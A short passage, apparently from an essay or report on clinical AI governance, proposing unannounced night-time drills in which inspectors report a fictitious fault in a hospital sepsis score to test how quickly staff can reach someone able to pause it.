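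An unannounced drill would give better evidence than surveys or interviews. An inspector could phone a sample of hospitals at night, report a fictitious fault in the sepsis score and time how long it takes to reach someone allowed to pause it. The hospital would not have to change the live model. The inspector could then ask the nurse in charge of one ward what the fallback is, and ask the model's owners for the log of the last pause.
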